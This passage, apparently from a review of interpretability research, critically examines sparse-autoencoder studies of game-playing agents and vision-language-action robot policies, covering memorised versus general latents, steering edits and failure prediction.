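The method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the PPO agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz concludes that the method suits only games with naturally discrete situations, because a cluster does not capture how the ball is moving. The limit of one atom per vector may have contributed as much to the failure. If the ball and paddle can each be in eight columns, K-means needs 64 clusters to cover every combination, while a dictionary with two active atoms needs only 16 atoms in total. Training a sparse autoencoder on the same vectors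 would help show whether the problem is the game or the clustering.

### Guessing a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sorts objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule the agent never sees. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that assign shapes to buckets, with every shape going in a different bucket under each rule. The first move is therefore a guess. If the game rejects it, the agent can infer that the other rule applies, and the trained agent typically switches to that rule.

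This agent is a transformer with six layers and 256 numbers per token. It chooses a move in three steps, first the two coordinates of an object and then a bucket. Each vector in the dictionary's training data comes from one of these steps. The autoencoder's loss has an extra term that rewards latents for predicting the agent's action scores.

To score the dictionary on a concept such as "the agent chooses a circle", Tan and colleagues collect all latents $j$ whose precision is at least $\tau$. They call this group $D_c(\tau)$ and measure how often at least one of its members fires when the concept is present:

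$$\mathrm{Recall}(c,\tau) = P\big(\text{some } j \in D_c(\tau) \text{ fires} \mid c \text{ is present}\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, recall averaged 78.5% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets. But the precision of each whole group of latents averaged only 72.2% for shapes and 51.3% for buckets, because different latents fire falsely on different inputs.

The score can also reward memorisation. A dictionary with a separate latent for every sampled decision would score perfectly, because each latent would fire only once, with a precision of 1. Tan and colleagues mention no minimum number of firings, and their dictionary has at least 34 latents for each of the 256 inputs. The extra loss term also encourages the latents to represent the agent's action, and the concepts are parts of that action.

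Individual latents are more informative. One fires at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing one rule. Another fires on squares that the agent correctly puts in bucket 2, a move that is right only under the other rule. These latents depend on the agent's strategy as well as the board. But Tan and colleagues did not edit any latents, so it is unclear whether the agent uses them. They also did not measure how well any latent tracks the rule the agent has inferred.

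### Memorised and general latents in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are transformers that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear in most of the studies. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs each movement as a series of tokens. π0.5 has 3 billion and adds a separate network, the action expert, which produces a sequence of upcoming movements. Both have one vector for each image patch, the closest counterpart to a grid position, though attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses these patch vectors and links some latents to a failure it calls state hallucination.

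Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, distinguish general latents from memorised ones. A general latent responds to the same motion or object in many episodes, while a memorised latent fires in only a few episodes or scenes, like the chess latents specific to one line of play. At most a tenth of the latents in their dictionaries were general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation and that larger datasets favour general latents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses four of their measures, such as the share of episodes in which a latent fires, and adds three more. It trains a classifier on hand-checked latents to sort the rest.

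Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low share of general latents to Swann and colleagues' choice to average all the vectors of a frame before training. Averaging mixes the whole scene into one vector, which a latent for that particular scene can reconstruct efficiently. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that averaging can also remove information the robot needs. When they replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions based on the average over 50 action tokens, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder explained more than 95% of the variance. A dictionary that handled each token separately preserved performance. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, averaging made no difference.

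Ahmed and colleagues trained their dictionaries on separate tokens and found latents in OpenVLA whose names held in a task not used to train the dictionary. Under the same rule, they could not name any neuron, raw coordinate or random direction. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared 81% to 83% of their named latents. These findings show that general latents exist, but the main results give the number of names that hold, not the share of all latents that are general, so most latents could still be memorised.

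The policies themselves may also have memorised their training scenes, in which case memorised latents would describe them correctly. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which slightly moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate to at most 38%. In their own experiment, they recorded activations during one task and inserted them during another, and the robot followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode fixed coordinates. But they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at every step, which left almost no computation between the inserted activations and the movement, so even a policy that generalised well would probably have repeated the recorded path.

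### Edits and failure warnings

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also trained dictionaries on separate tokens and tested whether the policies could run on the reconstructions. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the dictionary explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the policy's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA sets each part of a movement to one of 256 possible values, so a small error can lead it to the wrong value, and the errors add up over an episode. π0.5 outputs continuous movements and kept a success rate of at least 95% in every layer tested.

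Jin and colleagues then removed latents one at a time. They ranked the latents by how distinctly their activity changed at key moments of the arm's path, such as when it grasps an object. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing a top-ranked latent lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while removing a random live latent made no difference. In π0.5's vision-language part, no group of latents lowered success by more than 2.8 points on average. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked latent brought success close to zero, which suggests that these latents are needed for movement in general rather than for a particular event.

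Small edits can change how the robot performs a task without making it fail. Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert latent by 1.5 in each of two tasks, and the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher than usual while completing all 50 trials. However, they picked these two latents from the 12 they tried, and one of the two came from the random sample, so they didn't need the ranking to find it.

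Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed latents at high values to test whether the arm would move in the directions the latents were named for. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 directions. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random edits of the same size had little effect. In π0.5, latents that accurately predicted a movement pushed the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Supervised probes also pointed the wrong way, so the problem is not specific to the autoencoder.

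Latents also help predict failures, though only slightly better than the activations they come from. On π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues reached an area under the curve (the chance of ranking a failing run above a successful one) of 0.991 with named latents and 0.988 with the full activations. The latents also produced half as many false alarms.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, trained a dictionary on OpenVLA's first layer, averaged over image tokens. They reached a score of 0.81 with latents and 0.80 with raw activations. Before the point at which they estimated that failure becomes unavoidable, latents scored 0.71 and raw activations 0.65, with overlapping margins of error.

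The advantage of latents is that they may explain the warning. Rogers and colleagues found that the robot failed in 29 of the 30 runs where one latent was most active. In those runs, it tended to stay nearly still next to the object it should have grasped. But some tasks are much harder than others. The robot completed one task with two moka pots only 12% of the time, so a latent that only detected a hard task would also predict failure well. This latent covers four tasks, so that explanation is less likely but not ruled out.

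### Convolution, size or training on actions

The Ms. Pac-Man and Go studies both examined dense layers, so they cannot show whether convolution is a problem, but they do suggest that simple games need few features. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives more direct evidence of this from Atari agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights during training. In a dense layer of 64 units, these agents used 1 to 11 units for Pong, 19 to 26 for Breakout and about 42 for Space Invaders. If a game needs fewer dimensions than the layer has units, the network does not have to use superposition.

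Agents with trained convolutional layers used 55 to 64 units, but that does not mean they represented more features. In a later layer of these agents, Norton found 51 active units but a participation ratio of about 3.6, meaning that most of the variation in activity lay along about four directions. The participation ratio is not a count of features either, because directions with little variation can still matter.

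Dictionaries trained on large networks can also have few live latents. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, only 3.1% of the 32,768 latents that Jin and colleagues trained were live. That is about 1,000 live latents, fewer than the layer's 4,096 units, as in most of the Ms. Pac-Man dictionaries. A lack of variety in the data could contribute in both cases, since each OpenVLA dictionary was trained on a single set of simulated tasks. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 94.1% of the latents at layer 0 were live on the same tasks.

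Dictionaries can still be useful for models trained on actions. Ahmed and colleagues found named latents in OpenVLA but nothing comparable in single units. However, such models start out as vision-language models, and many of their features may come from that earlier training. In the action experts, which produce the movements, raw coordinates could also represent some motion concepts, and the dictionary's advantage over them was largest for the state of the robot and its surroundings. Similarly, the Sokoban agent's channels already represented the next move well, so concepts close to the output may need no dictionary in either kind of network.

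The rule-discovery agent would be a cleaner test, because it is a transformer that learned only from choosing actions. If its latents clearly outperformed its 256 raw coordinates, training on actions would be a less likely explanation for the Sokoban result. Tan and colleagues did not make this comparison.
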